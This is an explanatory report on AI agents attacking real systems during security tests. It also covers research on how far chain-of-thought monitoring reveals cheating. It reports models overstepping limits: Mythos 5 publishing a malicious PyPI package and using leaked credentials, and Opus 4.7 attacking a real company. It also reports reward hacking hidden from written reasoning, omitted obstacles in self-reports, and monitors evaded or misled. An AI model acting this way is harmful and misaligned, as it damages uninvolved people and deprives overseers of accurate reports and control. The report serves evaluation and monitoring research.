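In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had said they believed the systems were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew much of this, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. The new assessment rested mainly on a closer reading of the models' actions and written reasoning. Anthropic also questioned the models at chosen points in the transcripts and reran them from such points after changing what they had seen.

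### Opus 4.7: a real company, assumed to be in scope

Claude Opus 4.7 had to break into a fictional company's chat application and find a user's name. After more than 1,800 actions without success, it found a real company with a nearly identical name and attacked that instead. It downloaded user records and deleted an account. Four runs attacked the same company.

Opus 4.7 identified the company as real. In one transcript, it counted 433 users and called them real app users. In two of the four runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. It did not stop any of the four runs on the grounds that the system was real.

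To find out why, Anthropic paused the transcript at various points during the attack and questioned the model. In 89% of its answers, Opus 4.7 said the company was real, and in 75% it said it had permission to access the system. When Anthropic asked who had granted that permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model always admitted that it had none.

Opus 4.7 acted against the real site in about 69% of reruns from the original transcript, and in about 67% when Anthropic added a registration record showing that the business was years old. A notice on the site forbidding access cut the figure to about 23%, and in most of those reruns the model only read data. A direct note from the operator cut it to zero. The model was therefore willing to attack a real company, but it mostly stopped when told that it lacked permission. Its main failure was that it rarely questioned whether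 it was authorised, doing so in only 1.5% of reruns.

### Mythos 5: a simulation it had reason to doubt

Mythos 5's case is harder to excuse. Its task included a document that told a fictional company's staff to install a software package that did not exist. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and wait for the company's systems to install it. Anthropic thinks this may have been the intended solution if the registry had been simulated.

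But the registry was the real PyPI, and Mythos 5 needed an email address to register. To get one, it tried to obtain a phone number and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for it, before finding a free email service that worked. PyPI removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had installed it. One belonged to a security company whose scanner leaked its login credentials, and the model used them to get into the company's database.

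Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if this were the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. It barely reconsidered that conclusion, and when security scanners installed the package, it assumed they were scripted characters.

Anthropic tested whether this was an honest mistake by showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 the output of each command from the run, one at a time, and asking whether it came from a real system. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as real, while during the run the model had clearly treated about 1% as signs of the real internet. Nobody had asked the model to assess each output then, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

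The reruns are stronger evidence against the explanation that the model attacked because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation. Stronger evidence that the internet was real, presented just before the model committed to its plan, raised the share of reruns in which it said the internet was real from about 11% to 88%. The model still went ahead with the attack about as often as before. If its belief in the simulation had caused the attack, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common.

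When Mythos 5 was told outright, in one line, that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet, it never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. It would not attack a system it had been told was real, but whenever there was room for doubt, it went ahead despite a large risk that the system was real. Anthropic describes this as recklessness, along with reasoning biased towards continuing. Tools for reading the model's internal state found weak signs of doubts that it never wrote down, but Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive.

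### Two models that tried to check or give up

An internal Anthropic research model lost its target partway through a run, when the environment shut the target machine down after 24 hours. The model reasoned at length and ran tests to determine whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete replica. It then scanned nearby addresses, took the machines it found for other contestants' targets and broke into some of them. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

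The reruns make this look more like luck than a hopeful sign that newer models respond better, which is how Anthropic presented it in July. When Anthropic restarted the model from the moment it recognised the company, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. Changing the instructions had a much larger effect. When they gave the model a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, it always used the command within four turns of finding that its target had gone.

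The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, realised that the task was now impossible and used a command meant to end the run. The command failed because of another misconfiguration. The model tried to give up seven more times, and in between it broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information. Its reasoning almost always treated the machine as part of the exercise. Unlike most of OpenAI's agents in July, this model tried to stop and couldn't, so the faulty set-up explains much more of its behaviour than of theirs.

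### Irregular's tests of other developers' models

OpenAI reported a similar case from the same kind of test on 4 August. Irregular had told the company on 29 July that an OpenAI model had exploited a real website whose address happened to match the name of a fictional target. The model had also found login credentials and used them to operate the site. Like the Claude models, it had been told that it had no internet access.

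OpenAI says the model mistook the site for part of the simulation. It does not name the model or quote its reasoning, so this explanation has the same weakness as Anthropic's first account. OpenAI also says Irregular has reported related incidents involving other labs in the same environment.

### Which cases were cheating

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) treated AISI's and Irregular's disclosures as part of a growing series of unsanctioned actions. That accurately describes what happened to the victims but leaves out a difference in the instructions. AISI's prompt listed the networks the models could attack. Irregular's tests, as far as the two companies describe them, included a false statement about the internet, and Anthropic says its prompts listed no systems as in or out of scope.

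Opus 4.7 inferred that everything it could reach was a target because it could reach the company from the exercise network. Nobody had told the Claude models this. The prompt made the inference easier, since it would have been correct for a model without internet access.

| Case | What the model made of its target | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and the maintainer (AISI) | Seems to have wrongly linked the project to the task; planned to deceive its reviewers | Cheating, though it may not have known that the people were real |
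| GPT-5.6 Sol (AISI) | OpenAI does not report its reasoning | Cheating by AISI's definition; knowledge unknown |
| Opus 4.7 | Real company, assumed to be in scope | Mistaken scope, which it failed to check |
| Mythos 5 and PyPI | Simulated, despite strong evidence against this | Faulty set-up at first, then reckless disregard |
| Internal research model | A replica, until it recognised a company | Mistaken scope, with some biased reasoning |
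| Early Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Mistaken scope, after failed attempts to stop |
| OpenAI model (Irregular) | Part of the simulation, according to OpenAI | Probably mistaken scope, on thin evidence |

In the two AISI cases, the models left the networks named in the prompt to find another way to the flag, which counts as cheating under AISI's definition regardless of what they knew. The PyPI case is the hardest to classify. Mythos 5 broke no stated limit, but it had written down why its plan would be wrong if it were on the real internet, and then went ahead without properly checking whether it was.

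A mistake about scope is still a safety problem. Clients expect a human security tester to confirm that a system is theirs before attacking it, and several of these models had more than enough evidence to warrant checking. Anthropic also found that a monitor reading Mythos 5's reasoning would probably have missed the PyPI attack, because the monitor also accepted the model's description of the environment as a simulation.

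### Simulated versions of the attacks

AISI and Anthropic have since moved such tests into full simulations, where any maintainer a model attacks is fictional. On 28 September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

The scenario has much in common with the July incident. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, drawing on OpenAI's system card, says that in independent tests Astra targeted simulated maintainers and created fake identities. Sometimes it asked for permission, received no approval and continued anyway. Continuing after asking is worse than anything in AISI's account of July, because the request shows that the model had recognised it might need permission.

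AISI calls the test a new evaluation and does not describe it in its summary as a reconstruction of the July incident. Mythos 5 carried out the supply-chain attack in July, but this test compares OpenAI's models, so it does not show whether Astra is more prone to such attacks than Mythos 5.

OpenAI's own tests suggest the opposite. In its system card, OpenAI says that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at "staying within its authorized scope", and its safety overview reports fewer destructive or unauthorised actions in browsing and office work. Both sets of results may be right, because OpenAI's evidence includes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, where a model seldom has a reason to attack anyone, whereas AISI looked specifically at supply-chain attacks. Astra is also much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, so some of the increase AISI found may reflect greater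 skill rather than willingness.

Anthropic built simulated CTF tasks whose only solution was out of scope, modelled on its own incidents and AISI's. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or planting malicious code, in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give.

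In every harmful run that Anthropic reviewed, the model's reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way, this time correctly. A simulation can reproduce the maintainer, the registry and the impossible task, but a model that attacks because it recognizes the simulation is not repeating Mythos 5's mistake on PyPI, which was to treat a real system as fake.

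## How much written reasoning discloses, across the cases and in experiments

The table below compares the main cases on the three disclosure questions. "Not published" marks runs whose reasoning outsiders have not seen. The last row covers AISI's simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra, described in Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

| Case | Mentioned? | Recognised as out of bounds? | Admitted afterwards? |
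|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, Docker host | Not published | Not published | Not reported |
| o1-preview, chess | Yes, in its scratchpad | Partly | Not reported |
| GPT-5, board games | Yes, in summaries | Sometimes | Not reported |
| o3, METR's tasks | No rate published | Yes, in METR's view | Yes, when asked |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's tasks | Not published | Not published | Not reported |
| GPT-5, Cybench look-up | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
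| Qwen 3.6 Plus, Cybench look-up | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| AISI's five models | Often not, where readable | Sometimes | Inconsistently |
| Unnamed model, AISI's unsolvable task | Not published | Not published | Not reported |
| OpenAI's ExploitGym agents | Yes, openly | Often | Nobody could ask |
| Mythos 5, project maintainer | Yes | Unclear | Denied it during the run |
| Opus 4.7, real company | Yes | Rarely | Only under questioning |
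| Mythos 5, PyPI | Yes | Only if the internet was real | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra, simulated attacks | No rate published | Often noted the scope | Not reported |

The last column is mostly empty because few evaluators asked their models anything afterwards. The middle column is fuller, and it shows that models that recognised a limit usually went past it, partly because a model that stopped would not have been counted as a case. The wording of the limit also matters, as Astra's simulated attacks fell substantially when AISI told it that anything not specifically listed was out of scope.

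Evaluators tend to publish the most striking passages, so the table is a poor guide to how often models disclose what they do. Controlled experiments are a better guide because the researchers plant the shortcut themselves, so they know in which runs a model used it and can count how often the model disclosed doing so.

### Hints that change an answer

In April 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 test questions with hints about the answer, and when a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it in 25% of those cases and R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).

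Nobody told the models to ignore the hints, so using one was not cheating. Chen and colleagues came closer to testing cheating in a second experiment, where they gave the models an exploit to learn by rewarding them for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers instead of mentioning the shortcut.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports much more disclosure. It covers 12 open-weight models and 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the answer.

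| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and final answer (the remainder) | 32.3% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The reasoning therefore acknowledged the hint in about 88% of cases, while the final answer did so in only about 33%. This matters for the hacking cases because users often see only the final answer. An evaluator who can read only final answers will probably miss much of what the model put in its reasoning. Questioning the model may recover some of it. OpenAI found that asking models follow-up questions and checking the reasoning behind their replies made the models easier to monitor.

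Neither 88% nor Chen's 25% can serve as a general rate of disclosure, because the two figures are too far apart. The studies used different models, and in the larger study disclosure varied widely between models and between types of hint.

Counting mentions may also be the wrong measure of faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that a chain of thought can leave out a hint and still reflect how the model reached its answer, because the hint can shape the written steps without being named. According to Exame, other measures of faithfulness accepted more than half of the explanations that had failed the mention test for some models. This is a good defence of the models' reasoning as an explanation, but it is less useful for detecting cheating, because a monitor needs some sign of the shortcut in the text.

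### Harder shortcuts leave more in writing

In August 2025, METR gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When models needed written reasoning to use a clue, a monitor almost always detected that they had used it. The monitors also detected complex reasoning more reliably than simple reasoning.

Emmons and colleagues found a similar pattern in Google's Gemini models. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026), Dhoot repeated their experiment on 11 models from six families. For each model, Dhoot picked 60 questions it could usually answer correctly, so a switch to a wrong hinted answer was unlikely to be a guess.

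A simple hint stated the option directly, while a complex hint required the model to calculate it. For example, the model might have to multiply 27 by 14, divide the result by 4 and convert the remainder to a letter, with A as 0. The remainder is 2, so the hint points to C.

Models sometimes choose the hinted option without seeing a hint, so Dhoot subtracted that baseline. With simple hints, models followed the hint without disclosing it 3 to 38 percentage points more often than the baseline, with GPT-5.5 the highest. With complex hints, the largest excess was 5 points. Models that followed a complex hint worked through the calculation openly.

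In another part of the study, nearly every model could decode nearly every hint when it had room to reason in writing, so the low figure for complex hints probably has more to do with willingness than ability. A model that has just spelled out how someone hid a letter in a sum may be less likely to choose that letter over its own answer. Dhoot acknowledges, however, that the models may have ignored the complex hints because they could not decode them.

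### Monitors that read reasoning and monitors that read only actions

Evaluators have an agent's commands as well as its reasoning. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied how much the reasoning adds, using agents that wrote code. They had a separate model read the agents' reasoning for evidence of reward hacking and compared it with a monitor that saw only actions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) concludes from this line of work that the monitor need not be as good at coding as the agent, so a cheaper model can scan the reasoning continuously and pass some of it to people. It also warns that the result is specific to the models, tasks and kinds of reward hacking that the researchers tested.

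OpenAI's later and broader comparison, *Monitoring Monitorability*, reports that monitors with access to reasoning did better than monitors that saw only actions, and that longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor. OpenAI also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but costs more to run.

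In a recent AISI test, however, the reviewer missed more violations when it could read the reasoning. According to Exame, AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra review records from a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra had committed violations. The reviewer missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's system card does not give the number of records or explain why the reviewer did worse with the reasoning. AISI notes that models from one family may share blind spots. It could not easily check this with another developer's model because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process full reasoning only with OpenAI's models.

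One possible explanation is that the reasoning persuaded the reviewer. A chain of thought contains evidence about an action and often also the model's argument for taking it. Anthropic ran into this problem with Mythos 5's attack through PyPI, where a monitor would probably have accepted the model's belief that it was in a simulation.

In experiments in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), models submitted code that contained a reward hack, while their reasoning left it out or presented it as legitimate or even as a precaution. The models could still recognise these mechanisms as reward hacks, but excused them when judging their own work. A monitor would have a better chance of catching these hacks if it checked the code first than if it started from the explanation.

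### Whether silence means concealment

AISI found that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases. The model may have been hiding something, or it may not have needed written reasoning to run a single command, whether or not a rule forbade the command.

If models write little to hide cheating, they should write less before a forbidden action than before a permitted one of the same difficulty. If they write little because the action is easy, they should write about the same amount before both. AISI did not publish this comparison for Opus 4.7.

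The hint experiments mostly suggest that models leave a hint out of their written reasoning when they can use it without writing out the steps. Models followed simple hints without mentioning them and worked through complex ones openly. Deliberate concealment does not easily explain this pattern, because a model trying to hide a hint's influence could have ignored the complex hints or disguised the calculation.

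How easily a model can decode a hint only partly explains whether it mentions the hint. Dhoot measured how much each model needed written reasoning to decode each kind of hint by comparing its accuracy with reasoning and when it had to answer immediately. Where models could decode a hint without writing anything, they usually wrote out the steps anyway. When they followed a hint, they failed to mention it less than 30% of the time in every combination of model and task. Dhoot suspects that training has given models this habit, and that training against monitors could remove it. The habit also varies by model. Given the same simple hints, gpt-oss-120b almost never followed one without mentioning it, and GPT-5.5 did so most often.

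Exploits learned in training look more like deception. Ease could explain why the models in Chen's second experiment left out the hint, but not why they wrote a false argument for the wrong answer, which took more words than giving no argument. Even so, the false argument does not prove that they intended to deceive. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever text came before a reward, so a model may learn to write a plausible-looking argument for the rewarded answer without planning to fool a reader, though the argument would mislead a monitor in much the same way.

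This helps to explain why the hacking cases differ so much. Searching for a published walkthrough can take one short command. The break-in at Hugging Face took days of planning, and the agents wrote a great deal because they had to work out each stage as they went. A monitor that reads reasoning should therefore do better on long, improvised attacks than on quick look-ups or tricks that a model has already learned. The cases also differ because Opus 4.7 adjusts how much it writes from step to step.

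Long attacks are often more dangerous, so this is fairly good news for now. But which tasks are easy depends on the model. Most of the models in Dhoot's study needed written reasoning to multiply multi-digit numbers, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not. As models improve, they will be able to do more of an attack without writing out their reasoning.

### GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor

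OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out.

OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) that monitorability had fallen from GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information in it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as saying that the decline held "across most output token lengths" (a token is a word or part of one). So shorter reasoning is unlikely to be the whole cause.

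OpenAI measured how well models control their reasoning by asking them to change it in specified ways, on more than 13,000 tasks. Financial Express reports that for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had welcomed its models' poor control in a post titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

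The 60.9% measures Astra's ability to edit its reasoning when asked, and does not show that it does so unasked. Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors in adversarial tests, but OpenAI stresses that those findings come largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to do so, and that it saw no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. In AISI's simulated attacks, Astra often noted the scope of its task before exceeding it, which suggests that its reasoning still reveals a lot.

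OpenAI points out that Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol overall. In the simulation built on internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. The decline in monitorability makes this result harder to interpret. If the flags depended partly on what the models wrote, a model that disclosed less in writing would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better. To distinguish better behaviour from reduced disclosure, OpenAI would need a check based only on the models' actions.

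The model's design may have contributed. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass the text through the same layers of the network several times before producing the next word. This lets a model do more calculation without writing it out. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune worried less about Astra than that other companies might follow its example and extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard.

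OpenAI expects the decline to continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how much a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control the one it writes. Models that were better at predicting text after their first stage of training could do more without written reasoning, as could models with some design changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the chain of thought. They call both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

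Models' self-reports may also be getting worse. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that its next models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Zvi expects monitoring of reasoning will soon have little value where it matters most, but he accepts that, for now, monitors that see both reasoning and actions could catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

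### Why OpenAI keeps graders from seeing reasoning

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which automated graders score a model's attempts. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends withholding a model's step-by-step reasoning from graders, so that models do not learn to evade the monitors that read this reasoning. It also recommends that graders still penalise attempts to exploit the test environment.

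Suppose a model attempts a coding task three times. It solves the task honestly once, cheats once while writing that it is cheating, and cheats once without mentioning it. If the grader checks the reasoning and penalizes the admission, it will reward the first and third attempts, so training will strengthen silent cheating along with honest work. Grading only the result may reward both kinds of cheating, but it doesn't discourage the model from writing about them, so a separate monitor can still detect the cheating. Baker and colleagues saw the first outcome in practice when agents under strong training pressure against a monitor kept exploiting the tests while their reasoning looked harmless.

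OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that, against its own rule, graders had accidentally seen chains of thought in some of the training of recent models. Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's evidence that this had not damaged monitorability and mostly agreed with the analysis. METR had counted OpenAI's avoidance of such training as a reason for reassurance about GPT-5.6 Sol, and the accidents weaken that reason somewhat.

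Keeping graders away from the reasoning removes only one cause of reduced monitorability. Astra's monitorability fell even though OpenAI had this policy, and Pachocki and colleagues list several causes that don't involve grading the reasoning.

Training may also be able to make reasoning more monitorable. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a final stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The reward does not depend on a monitor's verdict, so there is no monitor for the model to learn to fool. Monitorability improved in all three models they tested, each of which had become less monitorable in a different way: one through compression of its reasoning, one through training against a monitor and one through training on synthetic documents.

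A chain of thought can predict an action well without calling it forbidden. If a model writes "fetch the solution page", a monitor can tell what it will do next but not whether it knows the rules. The method might therefore increase how often models mention cheating more than how often they recognise it as cheating. Bakker and Anwar's three models had also lost their monitorability in known ways, which may be easier to reverse than whatever happened in Astra.

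## How exploits were noticed, and what that means for test design

In the documented cases, the first sign of cheating often came from sources such as a network traffic alarm or an implausibly high score, rather than from a model's written reasoning.

| What gave the cheating away | Cases | When |
|---|---|---|
| Security alarm | AISI's unsolvable task and its July runs; OpenAI on 27 June and 19 July | During runs |
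| Outage | OpenAI's package server, 4 July | During runs |
| Score that looked wrong | o3 on METR's tasks; GPT-4o agents on CVE-Bench | Afterwards |
| People reading transcripts | METR's checks; probably o1-preview's Docker run | Afterwards |
| Monitor or AI reviewer | CAISI's search; AISI's study of five models; Anthropic's search of old runs | Afterwards |
| Report from outside | Hugging Face's disclosure; Irregular's notice to OpenAI | Afterwards |

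The exploits noticed during a run were all caught by ordinary computer security or maintenance. These tools watch machines and networks, so they can detect a port sweep or a misused password, but nothing would trigger them when a model opens a published walkthrough or returns an answer that the scorer left in memory. Transcript review can catch both, but in these cases it came too late to protect anyone the model had attacked. OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have caught the July agents in time, but it has published no test of this.

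An alarm's usefulness also depends on how people respond to it. OpenAI's staff traced the 27 June alert to the right test and let the run continue.

Reports from victims are the least dependable way to discover exploits. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the intrusion, but OpenAI did not connect it with its agents until an alarm went off on OpenAI's own systems. None of the three organisations in Anthropic's first search had contacted Anthropic.

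### Transcript review as a method

In transcript review, evaluators read a sample of transcripts, decide what to look for, and then search the rest with simple programs or AI models. AISI published an early example in 2025. It had run nine models on 71 of its private CTF tasks, with ten attempts at each, producing 6,390 transcripts.

AISI's staff first read a selection of failed runs and noticed that some models refused the task or gave up partway. They then used programs to measure the length of every transcript, the mix of messages in it and the tools the model used. Finally, they searched for particular phrases and had GPT-4.1 label messages from a subset of the runs.

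Simple counts exposed the most serious problem. About 30% of one model's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and in those transcripts 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model usually entered this apology in the tool for submitting flags, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The scorer had recorded these runs as failures to hack, even though the model had never tried.

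AISI was looking for refusals and technical faults, which make a score too low, whereas cheating makes it too high. The same method works for cheating, because a pass rate hides both problems. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), the joint guide to which CAISI contributed, suggests reading passes that took suspiciously few steps, and runs in which a model solved hard tasks after failing easier ones. Zhu and colleagues found the CVE-Bench shortcut from a clue similar to the second, when GPT-4o agents kept passing a task that should have been too hard for them. A low step count is a weaker clue on CTF tasks, because transcripts of fewer than 100 messages in AISI's data tended to be successes anyway.

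The labelling is fairly cheap. AISI paid about £30 to check 90 long transcripts for one behaviour. At that price, checking all 6,390 would cost about £2,100, probably less because many were shorter. AISI got more reliable labels by giving the model one message at a time, but this method can miss cheating that is only apparent from the order of events. For very long runs, *Transect* (2026) describes a tool that turns a transcript into an outline of the agent's activities, with links to the original passages.

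Dubois and colleagues also recommend checking some of the transcripts that the reviewer marked as clean, because this is the only way to find out what it misses. CAISI did not do this in its search.

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, point out that a reviewer cannot see a fault in the scorer or the test environment unless it affects what the transcript records. Transcripts can also be partly wrong, as about 7% of those from OpenAI's July runs were.

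### Why rare cheating is hard to screen for

A monitor can be accurate on most runs and still produce mostly false alarms if few runs involve cheating. Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 10,000 runs. A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating runs and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones will raise 90 true alarms and 198 false ones, so only 31% of its alarms are real. It will also miss the other 10 cheating runs.

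The next table applies the same monitor to different rates of cheating. All these figures are illustrative.

| Cheating runs in 10,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (0.3%) | 27 | 199 | 12% |
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 900 | 180 | 83% |

The top row matches the rate of successful cheating that CAISI found on Cybench. The bottom row is close to AISI's rates for attempted cheating, which The Decoder reports as 7.8% to 14.1%. With the same monitor, an evaluator could therefore trust most alarms in one study and few in another.

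A monitor with many false alarms is still useful if people check what it flags. In the 1% example, staff would read 288 transcripts instead of 10,000 and find 90 of the 100 that contain cheating. Failing every flagged run automatically would be a mistake, because it would penalise 198 runs with no cheating.

Real monitors can do much worse than the one in the example. Mohl and colleagues built AI reviewers to find several kinds of flaw, including runs in which the model had access to the answer, and compared their verdicts with those of human graders. The reviewer based on GPT-5.4 caught 70% of the runs with access to the answer and wrongly flagged 16% of the others. If 100 of 10,000 runs had this flaw, the reviewer would raise 70 true alarms and 1,584 false ones, so about 4% of its alarms would be real. A stricter version, which averaged the scores of two reviewers, caught 39% and wrongly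 flagged 4%, so about 9% of its alarms would be real.

Hacking tests were especially difficult for the reviewers. They flagged almost every CVE-Bench run for access to the answer, probably because the tasks themselves require the model to look for hidden information. Mohl and colleagues did not tune their reviewers to any one benchmark, and the graders counted some leaks that the model had not gone looking for. A monitor built for one set of CTF tasks and supplied with the official solutions, like CAISI's, should do better. But if 1% of runs involved cheating and the monitor caught 90% of those, its false alarm rate would have to be below about 0.9% for most of its alarms to be real.

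Evaluators can increase the share of alarms that are real by checking only the runs that passed. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 runs passed, 50 of them through cheating. The monitor in the example would raise 45 true alarms and 39 false ones, so just over half would be real. Checking only these runs is a sensible way to protect a score, but it would miss attempts to cheat in runs that failed, including the attack on AISI's infrastructure from the unsolvable task.

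Reading transcripts at random is a slow way to find cheating when it is rare. Mohl and colleagues calculate that, if reviewers notice 80% of violations, they would have to read about 75 transcripts and find none before they could rule out a violation rate of 5% or more, and about 375 to rule out a rate of 1% or more.

Measuring how much a monitor misses takes even more work. Mohl and colleagues estimate that it requires about 100 confirmed violations, which means reading around 1,000 transcripts if 10% contain one, or 10,000 if 1% do. Researchers can plant violations to get more examples, as Mohl and colleagues did while developing their reviewers, but planted cheating may be easier to spot than real cheating.

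### What impossible tasks explain

Many of the most serious cases began with a task that the model could not solve as intended. The target in o1-preview's Docker run had never started, AISI had misconfigured the task that led to the attack on its systems, and 93% of the tasks mentioned on the ExploitGym message board were ones that no OpenAI model had solved.

The pattern also appears outside hacking tests. OpenAI reports that on 8 May 2026, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet from online files it could not open. OpenAI had made the task impossible by accident. The agent worked on it for a long time and tried to break through the package server to reach the files, but failed.

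An impossible task encourages cheating for two reasons. The model has no honest way to pass, and a persistent model may keep searching for another route until its budget runs out, whereas it would have stopped once it solved a possible task. Some of the link between impossible tasks and cheating may therefore come from the extra time spent searching.

But models also cheat on tasks they can solve. Claude Opus 4.8 looked up Cybench answers it did not need, and some models in the games run by Gerson and Aditya cheated when they could have taken a legitimate hint instead. A single faulty task cannot explain AISI's results either. Mythos Preview tried to cheat in 37 runs, and if AISI gave it five attempts at each task, one faulty task could account for at most five of those runs.

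Impossible tasks do not always lead to cheating. On ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave up early, while OpenAI's research model rarely did. Impossible tasks are best understood as making cheating more likely and more prolonged, by an amount that depends on the model.

### CAISI's recommendations

CAISI recommends that evaluators review transcripts, close loopholes, state and enforce the rules, and standardise what agents may use.

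The main evidence for the first recommendation is CAISI's own search, which found false passes in tests that CAISI had already scored. CAISI also asks evaluators to publish their transcripts. SWE-bench does this, so when people discovered that models could read later versions of the code, outsiders could work out how much this had affected the leaderboard. Published transcripts and official solutions can end up in the training data of later models, so CAISI suggests releasing solutions only on request.

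Success rates fell after Zhu and colleagues repaired CVE-Bench, which is fairly good evidence that closing loopholes removes false passes. But restrictions can also block honest work. CAISI found that models mostly used the internet to install software. On hacking tasks they also read documentation, and for some cryptography tasks they consulted a public database of factorised numbers. CAISI therefore lets models install software and visit approved sites during hacking tests.

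That compromise would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents got out through the server that supplied their software. An evaluator who allows a single service has to secure that service against the model under test.

Clear rules take little effort to write, and they cut the number of cheated passes in the dreadnode study from 78 to 11. CAISI's reviewers also raised fewer false alarms once the prompts were clearer. However, an overly broad rule can stop a model from doing what a human expert would do. CAISI advises evaluators to state all the rules they intend to enforce and no others.

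Some models, such as Qwen 3.6 Plus on Cybench and many of the ExploitGym agents, knew the rules and broke them anyway, so rules alone would not have stopped them. For tests where violations are common, CAISI suggests using an AI judge to automatically fail any run that breaks a rule. This prevents cheating from raising the score, but counting those runs as zero can understate what the model could have done honestly, as METR's three ways of scoring such runs show.

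CAISI argues for standardisation from its own experience. It had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and it learned this only by reading their transcripts. A published specification would make scores comparable, and outsiders could suggest changes when someone finds a new loophole. Benchmark developers would have to write the specification and keep it up to date, and it would do little to stop a model that ignores the limits.

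### Checking that tasks can be solved

Broken tasks are common enough to justify checking for them. While preparing NYU CTF Bench, a collection of 210 older competition tasks, Lee, Bae and Yun (*CTFusion*, 2026) found missing files, incomplete materials or an inconsistent set-up in 21 of them.

The most direct way to check that a task works is to run a known solution, as Zhang and colleagues do for Cybench. The check works best immediately before each evaluation, because a task that worked last month can fail to start today. Checking then would probably have caught the fault that led to o1-preview's Docker exploit.

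For real software vulnerabilities, the work required can be prohibitive, since someone must first write a working attack. OpenAI could instead have dropped the 198 ExploitGym tasks that its models had never solved. That would probably have removed most of the activity on the message board, but also the hardest solvable tasks, which would reveal a new level of ability.

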